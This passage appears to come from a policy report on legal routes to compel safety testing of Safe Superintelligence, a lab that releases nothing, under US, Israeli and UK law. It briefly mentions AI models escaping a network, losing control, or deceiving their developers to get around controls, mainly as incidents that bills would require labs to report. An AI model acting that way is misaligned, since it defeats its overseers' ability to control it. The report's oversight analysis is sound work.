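Nvidia and Alphabet are American, so their investments don't qualify. Reuters reported in 2024 that SSI's first round also included DST Global, an investment firm with offices in several countries. It isn't publicly known whether DST counts as foreign for this purpose or received any special rights. The committee can review old deals that nobody reported to it, so it could ask about this one.

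A new foreign investor would give the committee more leverage over SSI. If a Gulf state's fund offered SSI $3 billion for a board seat, the committee could take 45 days to review the deal and another 45 to investigate it, and the president would then have 15 days to decide. The committee could approve the deal on condition that SSI kept the fund away from the weights, appointed a government-approved security officer and let outside auditors in. A company that breaks such an agreement can be fined as much as the value of the deal.

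These agreements can require extensive access to a company's technology. TikTok negotiated a draft under which Oracle would have inspected its source code, though the government never accepted it. CAISI could argue that the committee has to know how dangerous a model is before it can judge the harm from a foreign investor seeing it. That argument is reasonable, but the conditions must address risks that arise from the deal, and a test for whether the model deceives its own developers would be hard to justify on those grounds. SSI can also avoid these agreements by taking only American money, which it has had no trouble raising.

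### Federal Trade Commission demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

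This kind of inquiry fits SSI badly because it needs some link to a practice that might deceive or harm consumers, and SSI has no consumers. If the company misled its investors, securities regulators would handle it. The FTC could argue that a model escaping from SSI's network would harm consumers who had never heard of the company, but a court might require more than a possibility of harm.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is more useful because it lets the commission order a company to file a special report on its business without suspecting it of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking about large companies' investments in AI developers. Nvidia's $5 billion investment in SSI would fit a second study of this kind very well, and SSI would have difficulty arguing that it is too small to include. The FTC could ask what Nvidia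 saw before it invested, including which models, and what rights it received.

The FTC can use a section 6(b) order to get written answers and documents. In a consumer-protection investigation it can also demand electronic data, which includes model weights, but it is not known to have asked any developer for weights in order to test them. It would also have trouble passing confidential material to CAISI, because the law mainly allows it to share such material with law-enforcement agencies.

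### Federal purchasing conditions

A government that buys a model can require testing in the contract without any new law. It can also ask for reduced safeguards, the model's full reasoning and anything else the seller will agree to. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials care a lot about such terms and that a company can refuse them.

SSI sells nothing, so the government has no contract with it that could require testing. Officials could try to work through SSI's suppliers, since Nvidia and the big cloud companies all sell to the government. But a clause in Nvidia's contract normally covers the chips the government buys, and requiring Nvidia to make its other customers accept testing would have almost nothing to do with that purchase.

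Leases of federal land are a more promising route to access. If SSI or its cloud provider leased a federal site for a data center, the lease could require tests of the models trained there. Under President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which Trump has since revoked, such leases were to require national-security evaluations. SSI might accept this condition if the site came with electricity, but so far it has found its computing elsewhere.

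### Congressional subpoenas

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony from almost anyone, including a lab with no revenue, customers or releases. The subpoena must serve a legitimate legislative purpose, and with several AI bills pending, deciding how to regulate labs that release nothing clearly qualifies. Witnesses can't withhold information because it is a trade secret, though committees often agree to protect trade secrets.

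A congressional committee could call Sutskever to testify under oath about the same things a section 705 order could cover, and probably sooner, because no agency would have to define an inquiry first. Most companies negotiate once a subpoena looks likely. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce its subpoenas. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, in October 2015 but did not win a court order until August 2016. At the fastest growth rate assumed earlier, a lab's effective compute would increase about 17-fold in ten months.

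A congressional subpoena has two serious weaknesses for an official who wants SSI tested. Normally only a committee's majority can issue one, so a senator in the minority can write letters but can't compel an answer. Congress can also publish what it learns, and a member who read SSI's methods aloud in the chamber would be immune from suit. SSI would therefore rather answer to CAISI than to a committee, and an official can fairly point this out when negotiating.

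A House subpoena expires with the Congress that issued it, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A committee that wanted SSI's documents would do better to start after that. Even then, it would have no testers of its own, and a subpoena for "papers" has never been used to run a model.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy such a system without taking part.

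The bill requires every covered developer to take part in the program and give the Energy Department what it requests, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. The clause that sets this duty does not mention deployment. The bill defines "deploy" as to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access" to a system "outside the custody of the developer", which would leave SSI out if the duty depended on it. But a covered developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the duty could apply to SSI even if it releases nothing.

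The hypothetical lab passes 10^26 operations around 1 March, and the department could ask for the weights that month. It would not have to wait for the partner companies to get access in August, and it could still ask if the lab canceled the release.

SSI's lawyers could argue that a model nobody sells is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", a phrase that limits the definition of a developer. The government could answer that SSI works across state lines and national borders, and that a definition that starts with a training run can't depend on a sale. The government probably has the stronger argument, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding "including internal use".

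The penalty is at least $1 million a day, and it applies to refusing to cooperate as well as to unauthorized deployment. At the minimum rate, SSI would owe $365 million a year. The $8 billion it has raised would cover that for about two decades, but its investors would be unlikely to want that.

The bill's definition of "deploy" has no exception for evaluation, so a lab that let a private tester such as METR use its model might count as deploying it. That would matter only if the lab was already breaking the rules, but a lawyer could cite it as a reason to keep testers out.

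The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Nearly a year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Warner's bills and the objection of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual debate but fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. Two days later Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the November elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

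One objection is little evidence of how many senators support a bill, but Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, where most AI bills go, so Warner can't easily move the bill through committee instead. No later vote on it has been reported. It will expire with this Congress on 3 January unless both chambers pass it first, though Warner can introduce it again.

An official who hopes for a revived version should first check whether its trigger is a release or something earlier. A different Warner bill shows how that choice can go wrong. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or S.5061, has perhaps the most generous access terms of any American proposal. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency the model, its weights and the software needed to run it. The bill covers any model that shows, or could be modified to show, high ability at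 tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety, so a lab couldn't escape it by using less computation.

But the developer must give access 21 days before it "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" the model, and the provision's heading refers to public release. As with the executive order's 30 days, this deadline never arrives for a lab that releases nothing, so SSI could train a model that met every part of the definition without having any obligation to the NSA. The fine of at least $100,000 a day also accrues only while the model is available in commerce.

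*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that S.5061 would not let the government block a release or force a developer to fix anything. The NSA would only share guidance. The bill also doesn't cover what happens if testers need more than 21 days. Warner introduced it on 21 July with no co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

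### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in the House is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It relies on private auditors, incident reports and emergency orders instead of government testers, and it sorts developers into three levels:

| Level | Condition | Main duties |
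|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Reports incidents within 72 hours; publishes a report when it deploys a model |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publishes a safety framework; hires an annual auditor; reports risks from internal use every quarter; registers |
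| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hires a licensed organization for continuing assessment, including of internal use |

An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act counted only revenue, so it would have placed no obligations on a rich lab with no sales. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, and welcomes the later version for closing it.

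The bill only partly closes this gap. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to reach the higher levels, so a lab with no revenue stays at the lowest one however much it spends. At that level, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a model, that is, makes it available to a third party, so SSI would not have to publish one. It would have to report incidents, including theft of the weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. Those reports would be useful, but SSI would send Commerce nothing in a year without incidents.

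SSI may have more revenue than it seems, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". If the phrase includes interest, a lab that kept an average of $1 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $120 million over 36 months, more than twice the threshold. SSI would then count as a large developer once it had spent $1 billion on AI, which should be easy with Nvidia's money. It would have to let an outside auditor see its records, staff and systems, and report to Commerce on the risks of its internal use. SSI would dispute this reading, since accountants usually leave interest out of a technology company's revenue. The drafters could settle the matter by requiring either the revenue or the spending, instead of both.

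Section 8 covers SSI without any such argument. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This roughly means a danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An order can set conditions, so Commerce might let SSI keep using a model only with certain safeguards in place. Commerce might even count a CAISI test as a safeguard, though SSI would probably challenge that.

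The secretary would have difficulty getting the evidence for a finding. The Canary Institute notes that the bill gives Commerce no power to subpoena anyone or demand documents, and that only the very large developers have an assessor with a duty to raise the alarm. For a lab like SSI, the secretary would have to rely on the lab's own incident reports or on a whistleblower, whom the bill doesn't protect.

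House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Whether any bill gives CAISI power over a lab

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released for comment in June. It would have given CAISI a basis in law, with voluntary standards. Licensed private organizations would have audited the large developers and reported to CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. CAISI would have received the auditors' findings but could not have demanded access to a model.

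The FRONTIER Act moves this work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Warner's S.5061 sends models to the NSA, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill sends them to the Energy Department. None gives CAISI the power to demand a model from a lab. CAISI staff could still do some of the testing for another agency, as they already work with specialists from several agencies.

Senators also tried to write a bipartisan bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce anything before the election.

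State laws are no substitute for government testing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the statutes of California, New York and Illinois, which rely on published frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, outside audits rather than government testers.

### The case for mandatory access

The simplest argument for a general duty to allow testing is that voluntary testing covers only labs that agree to it, and even Anthropic withheld a model from British testers in September. A lab that cooperates also takes on a burden that its rivals can avoid. A general duty would remove that disadvantage, which may be why Amodei wants one.

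Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter to Senate leaders on 16 September that cites this year's incidents to argue for independent examination of models before they are deployed "both internally and externally". The signatories, who include Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, say that companies have not been fully open about loss of control with unreleased models. Few proposals from outside the AI safety field have so plainly treated internal use the same way as a launch.

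King & Spalding reports that leading developers have proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with industry. Brokers have to join FINRA because they do business with the public, so an AI version that copied this rule would not cover SSI, which does no business with the public.

### The case against it

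Labs most readily object to the delay. A 21-day wait for each test would keep new models out of use for about 50 days a year under the 4-fold rule, and critics add that Chinese labs won't wait for American testers. This is a real drawback, but a mandatory test could also find weak security that would let a Chinese service copy the model for free. Delay is a much stronger objection to a rule that forbids use until the government approves than to one that only gives testers access.

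The danger of concentrated power is harder to answer. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could end up with the weights of every frontier model in the country, including unreleased ones. One successful break-in would expose them all. The government could also use the models itself, and the bill directs the program to draw up options for managing superintelligence that include "potential nationalization". SSI's founders could reasonably find that alarming. A law could give testers most of what they need by letting them work at the lab and leaving the weights there. NetChoice, a technology trade group, raised a similar worry about trade secrets when it objected to the June draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

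Officials could also use testing to reward friends and punish critics. In August, Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained to the administration that its treatment of new models was unpredictable and its standards for judging them were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). The administration had already called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would not need Senate confirmation or have a fixed term, and the Canary Institute points out that a Supreme Court decision this summer ended protections against removal for agency officials.

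Supporters can reply that voluntary testing is already politicized, and that published rules would at least give a lab something to cite in court. Warner evidently sees no contradiction between distrusting this administration's oversight and wanting the law to require access. But the reply works only if the law limits officials' discretion. If they could demand any model they thought dangerous, they could easily use that power against one company. That would be fairly hard under a law that applied to every lab above a fixed threshold, kept testing on the lab's premises, and had a judge settle disputes.

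### How each power fits a lab that releases nothing

The table covers the powers as of early December 2026. The last three rows are bills that will expire on 3 January unless Congress passes them.

| Power | What brings it into play | What it yields | Fit to a lab that releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export license conditions | Sending a controlled item abroad or sharing it with foreign staff | Possibly a test of the model, as the price of a license | Partial; BIS would first have to control the lab's model |
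| Export record inspection | Any export, including technical knowledge | Documents | Fair for a lab with a foreign office, but narrow |
| Foreign-investment review | A foreign investor gains control, or special rights in a sensitive business | Documents; possibly the model, by agreement | Poor while the investors are American |
| FTC consumer-protection demand | A possibly unfair or deceptive practice | Documents and testimony | Poor without consumers |
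| FTC section 6(b) order | A business that affects commerce | Written answers and documents | Good |
| Federal purchasing conditions | A sale to the government, or a lease from it | Whatever the contract provides, including the model | None unless the lab wants a contract or a site |
| Congressional subpoena | A legislative purpose and a willing majority | Documents and testimony | Good, with a risk of publicity |
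| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training above 10^26 operations | Weights, code and data on request | Very good |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act | Introducing a dangerous model into commerce | Weights and software for the NSA | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties also need revenue | Incident reports; audits only with revenue; emergency limits on use | Partial, with no way to investigate |

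## When the lab is split between the United States and Israel

Every legal power described so far is American, but SSI also has an office in Tel Aviv. Israel has authority over that office and the people in it, whatever a court in California decides. An official should find out which parts of the lab are in which country before writing to the company.

### Facts to establish first

| Question | What is public about SSI | What would settle it |
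|---|---|---|
| Which company owns the research? | SSI calls itself American; its internal contracts are private | The contract between the American and Israeli companies |
| Is Tel Aviv a branch or a subsidiary? | A registration number that points to a subsidiary | The Israeli company register |
| Where are the weights? | Nothing | Storage records and access logs |
| Where are the computers? | Google Cloud was the main provider in 2025; Nvidia systems are on the way | Contracts with the providers |
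| Where are the key staff? | More than 50 people in two offices, with no published split | A staff list showing location and citizenship |

A branch is part of the American company, so an order to SSI covers it. A subsidiary is a separate Israeli company whose shares SSI owns, and an order to SSI covers its files only because SSI can tell the subsidiary what to do.

SSI seems to have a subsidiary in Israel. StartupIM's *Safe Superintelligence*, a startup database entry, gives the Israeli registration number 517028544. Numbers starting with 51 normally belong to companies formed in Israel, while branches of foreign companies get numbers starting with 56. Infoproff's *KIDSBARY LTD*, a page on a company-data site, shows that an unrelated company with a slightly higher number registered on 15 September 2024. SSI's Israeli company therefore probably dates from that summer, soon after the lab's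 founding. StartupIM's database is not very reliable, since in October 2025 it still listed Daniel Gross on the team and put the staff at ten at most.

Basic details in Israel's company register are free, and a paid extract lists a company's shareholders, directors and registered charges, according to Infoproff. SSI's extract should show a small lien in favor of Bank Leumi, which probably relates to SSI's rent, according to Globes' *AI startup Safe Superintelligence leases Tel Aviv offices*. It would not show who owns the research. American companies usually pay the costs of their Israeli research centers and own whatever the staff there invent, and SSI probably does the same.

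The Israeli share of the staff could be large. In April 2025, Globes' *SSI hiring dozens in Israel* reported that SSI was hiring "many dozens" of people in Tel Aviv, six weeks after the newspaper reported a hiring pause. The company leased half a floor at most, or about 830 square meters. At 15 square meters a person, that would fit the entire company.

Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* named several early recruits, including Yair Carmon, a machine-learning researcher on unpaid leave from Tel Aviv University. An industry executive told Globes that the staff share a single project and that there is "no real separation" between the two offices. If that is still true, an official can't treat the Tel Aviv office as secondary.

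Google Cloud was SSI's main computing provider, according to a TechCrunch source cited by Data Center Dynamics (2025). Google has data centers in both countries, so this doesn't show where SSI's computers are, and NVIDIA has not given a site for the new Vera Rubin systems. Israel is an unlikely place for them. In August 2026 its electricity regulator had stopped approving new data-center connections for four months, and the government planned to put its own supercomputer abroad because building there would be faster, according to Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*.

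### Territory, nationality and control of records

A state can make rules about what happens on its territory, and about its own citizens and companies wherever they are. States also claim some authority over acts abroad that threaten their security, although other governments often dispute such claims. But a state's officers can't enforce its rules in another country, for example by searching an office or seizing a computer, unless that country agrees.

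The United States has authority over the Palo Alto office because it is in the country, and over SSI as a whole because it is an American company. Israel has authority over the Tel Aviv office and over SSI's Israeli subsidiary, if it has one. An American who works in Tel Aviv is under the authority of both governments.

When American courts order a company to hand over documents, they care less about where a file is than about whether the company can get it. In the 1980s a federal court fined the Bank of Nova Scotia about $1.8 million for failing to hand over records on time from its branch in the Cayman Islands, where secrecy laws restricted disclosure. An order to SSI would cover files at a Tel Aviv branch in the same way.

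If a subsidiary holds the documents, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, also asks whether the parent company has a legal right to get them on demand. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), it refused to make an American accounting firm produce papers held by a Swiss affiliate because the firm had no such right. SSI would struggle to argue that it lacks this right if it owns all the subsidiary's shares and a contract gives it the research.

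If Israeli law forbade disclosure, an American court would weigh several factors before ordering it anyway. Under a 1987 Supreme Court case about a French aircraft maker, these include how important and specific the request is, whether the information came from the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and what each country has at stake. An official should therefore ask for particular files and be able to explain why nobody in Palo Alto has them.

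Testimony is harder to get than documents. American courts can summon a US citizen or resident from abroad but not an Israeli citizen who lives in Tel Aviv. They can order SSI to send a representative who has learned the answers, but that person may know less about the model than the researcher who built it.

### How US export rules treat staff in Tel Aviv

When an engineer in Palo Alto sends unpublished source code or technical plans to a colleague in Tel Aviv, US rules treat it as an export to Israel, even though they work on the same project. Explaining a controlled method over a video call also counts. If the colleague is, say, an Indian citizen without Israeli permanent residence, it can also count as sending the information on to India.

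Most exports of this kind need no license. The requirement depends on whether the technology is on a control list, where it is going and who will use it. General AI methods mostly aren't listed, so SSI's two offices can probably work together freely unless the Commerce Department sends the company a letter like the ones described earlier.

Although Israel is a US ally, it can't count on favorable treatment under these rules. The Biden administration's abandoned rule on exporting model weights favored 18 close partners but not Israel, so under it SSI would normally have needed a license to send its largest models to Tel Aviv.

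Two details of the export rules matter for tracing a model. Sending an end-to-end encrypted file out of the country generally doesn't count as an export until someone abroad can unlock it, so a lab could keep a locked backup in Tel Aviv without a license. Staff in Israel who only type questions to a model running in the United States don't receive its weights, although an answer containing controlled technology could be an export.

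### What Israeli law covers

Israel has no general AI statute. Its official policy, adopted on 13 December 2023, relies on existing regulators, "soft law" and international principles, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the policy leaves rules to the regulator for each sector, such as banking or health. The risks the policy identifies, such as discrimination, opacity and loss of privacy, mostly arise when a system makes decisions about the public. The Israel Innovation Authority (2025) published a national program that adds "regulatory sandboxes" for experiments and recommends rules compatible with other countries'. These measures give Israeli officials no reason to visit a lab with no users.

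The government has since created a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, and in June it approved a national program, according to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026). The directorate, which has about 20 staff, launched an institute in November to put AI to practical use. i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026) gives fourth-grade math and traffic on Highway 6 as examples of problems the institute might take on. Erez Askal, who heads the directorate, also spoke of defending AI systems, which could one day lead to testing. But no Israeli body is publicly known to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

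The National Cyber Directorate, which defends Israeli networks, would be the natural agency to run such tests. Its chief, Yossi Karadi, and Askal, a former commander of a military intelligence unit, know each other from their years in intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. That might help their agencies work together, but a secretive lab would probably see any test they ran as an intelligence operation.

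The pending National Cyber Defense Bill would give the cyber directorate firmer powers. It passed its first reading in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on 8 June 2026, and covers "essential organizations" and companies that provide digital and hosting services, according to Gornitzky's *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026). The sectors in the March draft include communications, energy, healthcare, hazardous materials and water, according to law.co.il's *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (2026). SSI doesn't belong to any of these. An Israeli company that stored SSI's weights might fall under the bill, but the bill deals with the security of services, not what a customer's model can do.

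Three older parts of Israeli law could matter more.

Israel's Privacy Protection Authority gained stronger powers to investigate and fine companies in August 2025. If SSI trains on Israelis' personal data, the authority could ask how it uses them, even though SSI has no customers. The authority would have no reason to ask whether the model can break into networks.

Israel also has its own export controls. The Defense Ministry licenses exports of military equipment and know-how under a 2007 law, and the Economy Ministry handles civilian goods and technology with possible military uses, following an international list. That list includes some hacking tools, but only those specially designed for hacking, so it probably doesn't cover a general model that hacks well. If Israel decided to control SSI's technology, the Tel Aviv office would need a license to send its work to Palo Alto.

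Israel's broadest powers over a lab are its emergency powers. The country has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948, which lets ministers control goods and services by order under a 1957 law. In 1974 they used that law to start licensing encryption. The government can also issue emergency regulations that override ordinary statutes for up to three months. In March 2020 it used them to let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, track the phones of people with Covid-19. The Supreme Court later ruled that the tracking could continue only with legislation. Israel could therefore probably find a legal basis to inspect or take a model held in Tel Aviv if ministers thought national security required it, but a routine safety test would not justify such a step.

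### Agreements between the two governments

The United States and Israel announced a Strategic Partnership on AI, Research, and Critical Technologies in January 2026, according to a compliance guide on SkillsMP, a directory of add-ons for AI agents. The guide treats the partnership as a signal that Israeli exporters should follow the AI risk framework written by NIST, which houses CAISI. The connection to CAISI is weak, and neither government is known to have used the partnership for testing, but it gives CAISI a reason to contact its Israeli counterparts.

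The legal-assistance agreements between the United States and Israel are poorly suited to a lab that refuses a safety test. A treaty in force since 1999 lets each country ask the other for evidence in criminal cases. The treaty would help if someone stole SSI's weights and fled to Tel Aviv, but refusing a test isn't a crime. The Hague Evidence Convention, which both countries have joined, covers civil and commercial court cases, not an agency's questionnaire. The United States also has agreements with Britain and Australia that let investigators in each country request data directly from the other's technology companies, but it has no known agreement of this kind with Israel.

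Both countries have signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* mentions Israel's part in the drafting committee. The convention mostly exempts research on systems not yet made available for use, so it has the same gap as the testing agreements.

Israel signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit, but it was not among the ten founding members of the international network of testing institutes that launched in November 2024, and it is not known to have joined since. CAISI could ask for Israeli help through the embassy, but it has no partner there for joint tests like those it ran with the British.

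### Weights in the United States, staff connecting from Tel Aviv

This is probably the most common arrangement for a company with a foreign research office, and it is the easiest for an American official to handle. CAISI can ask SSI for a test in Palo Alto just as it could if SSI had no Israeli office. BIS can demand documents, including access logs that show what the Tel Aviv staff do with the model. The main thing BIS cannot compel is testimony from Israeli citizens who stay in Israel.

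Israel's government can also ask for a test. To try to compel one, it could question the staff or search the office computers under a court order, but SSI could block its access to the model by closing the Tel Aviv accounts. The US government might also object if an Israeli official used an employee's login to reach a model in California.

The testing agreement still has to mention Tel Aviv. If the 14-day wait starts when anyone outside the training team first uses a model, a login from Israel should start it just as one from Palo Alto would. Tel Aviv is normally ten hours ahead of California, so its researchers could use a new model for a full working day before anyone in Palo Alto arrived at the office.

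### A copy of the weights in Tel Aviv

If an identical copy stays in the United States, American testers can use it and compare fingerprints to confirm that the two copies match. The Tel Aviv copy is mainly a security problem for them, since it gives thieves a second target. Because that copy is on Israeli territory, Israel can also inspect or seize it, with a court order in a criminal case or under emergency powers. Commerce could block such a copy in advance by requiring a license for it.

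If the only copy of the weights is in Tel Aviv, a US court could order SSI to bring it back, and SSI's managers in California could face contempt if they refused. But Israel could stop the weights from leaving.

WhatsApp sued NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, in federal court in northern California. The Guardian reported in 2024, citing leaked files, that Israeli officials had seized documents from NSO's offices in 2020 to keep them out of the case. NSO later offered to show some of its code, but only to an Israeli citizen in Israel. In December 2024 the court penalized NSO for withholding evidence and found it liable.

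The government would have to sue SSI in the same court. But the judge could punish NSO by ruling against it in a lawsuit it was already fighting. An agency that only wants to see a model would have no such lawsuit, so it would have to rely on fines and contempt. NSO also sold spyware under Israeli defense licenses, which gave Israel an unusually strong interest in protecting its secrets. Israel might care less about SSI's secrets, at least until it learned what they were.

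### A separate model trained by the Israeli subsidiary

If SSI's Israeli subsidiary trains its own model on computers in Israel, keeps the weights there and owns the model, CAISI can still ask for access. Its best approach would be through Sutskever, SSI's chief executive, who can presumably tell the subsidiary to cooperate. Testers would then have to travel to Tel Aviv. American officials normally need their embassy's clearance to work abroad, and the embassy would want to know that Israel had agreed.

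A demand for access is weaker here than in the other two arrangements. Commerce's 2024 reporting proposal might not have covered an Israeli subsidiary, but an agency could order the American parent to produce whatever it has a right to obtain from the subsidiary. That is probably everything if the parent owns all the shares. If outside investors owned part of the subsidiary, or the contract left the research with the Israeli company, SSI could argue that it has no such right. US export rules would have less effect too, because a model made in Israel doesn't automatically count as an American product.

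Israel would have the strongest claim to authority over this model but would lack the testers and AI law needed to exercise it. It could still block American access by declaring the work a controlled defense technology. The best precaution is for any agreement with SSI to define the lab as the company and every business it controls in any country, so that the agreement covers a model trained in Tel Aviv from the start.

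### Whether a lab could move to avoid a demand

Moving the weights is easy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could carry to Tel Aviv in under half an hour. But the move alone would achieve very little, because SSI would still control the file and an American court could still order SSI to produce it.

Moving it after a demand arrives, or because one is coming, could turn a dispute about testing into a crime. Under federal law, concealing records to obstruct an agency's investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. The commodities trader Marc Rich's company tried something like this in 1983, when it was paying a fine of $50,000 a day for withholding documents held in Switzerland. Federal agents stopped a plane in New York and found two trunks of the company's papers on board. The Swiss government then seized other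 documents to keep them from the Americans. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 1984 and paid about $200 million.

Moving the computers is much harder. Globes puts the price of a Vera Rubin processor at $135,000, so the $5 billion that Nvidia reportedly invested would buy about 37,000 of them. At an assumed 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 74 megawatts before cooling. A load that size needs the kind of grid connection that the Israeli regulator had stopped approving. Israel's only civilian supercomputer has about 4,000 processors. At the chip speed assumed earlier, it would take about two years to perform 10^26 operations, although its newer chips would probably cut that to less than a year. SSI could rent computers in a third country, but that country's government would have authority over them, and Commerce could require a license for the chips.

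SSI could also stop being an American company. Its investors would have to agree, and selling the research to a foreign owner would normally be taxable. If the tax authorities valued the research at the company's full $32 billion and taxed it all at the 21% corporate rate, the bill would be about $6.7 billion, most of what SSI has raised. The founders would also need a country to work in. If they chose Israel, its government might well take more interest in SSI's weights than CAISI does, because it wants an Israeli model of its own and its AI chief warns against depending on foreign companies.

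A less visible way to avoid testing is more plausible. SSI could keep its strongest model in Palo Alto, let CAISI test it, and do its most sensitive new work under the Israeli company's name. An official could notice this by asking every quarter for the number of training runs, chips and researchers in each office. If Tel Aviv had 25 researchers and no reported training runs, the official should ask what they were working on.

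## What the United Kingdom can ask for and require

Israel has authority over part of SSI but no testers to send there. Britain has experienced testers at AISI, but SSI has no known office, staff or users in Britain. British officials can ask SSI for a test but have almost no way to require one.

### AISI's legal position

AISI is a research organization inside a government department, and no statute gives it power over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it relies on the labs' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026). They warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that a company will act when AISI disagrees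 with it about safety.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the arrangement in July (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, even though none of these companies is incorporated or trains its models in Britain. That description is slightly odd for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. His main point was that the labs come to AISI because its testers are good, so anyone who wants to replace goodwill with a statute should show that the statute would work better.

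This argument is fair for companies preparing launches, but it gives no reason to expect SSI to cooperate. SSI has had the same chance to benefit from AISI's skill and is not known to have taken it. AISI could have tested an SSI model without the public knowing, since ministers refuse to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

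### The Bletchley undertakings and their early record

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed with ten governments and the European Union that governments should help test models before and after deployment. The companies did not promise access to any particular model or accept any deadline, and the agreement was not legally binding.

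Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had still not let the institute test a model before release. Google DeepMind had given some access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Companies wanted to know which tests the institute would run and how long they would take, and some feared that every country would soon want its own tests.

In May 2024, in the last report before that year's election, a Commons committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access in breach of the Bletchley agreement, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. No government is known to have published such a list. The only penalty would have been embarrassment, which would work poorly on SSI because it did not exist at the time of the summit and so has broken no promise.

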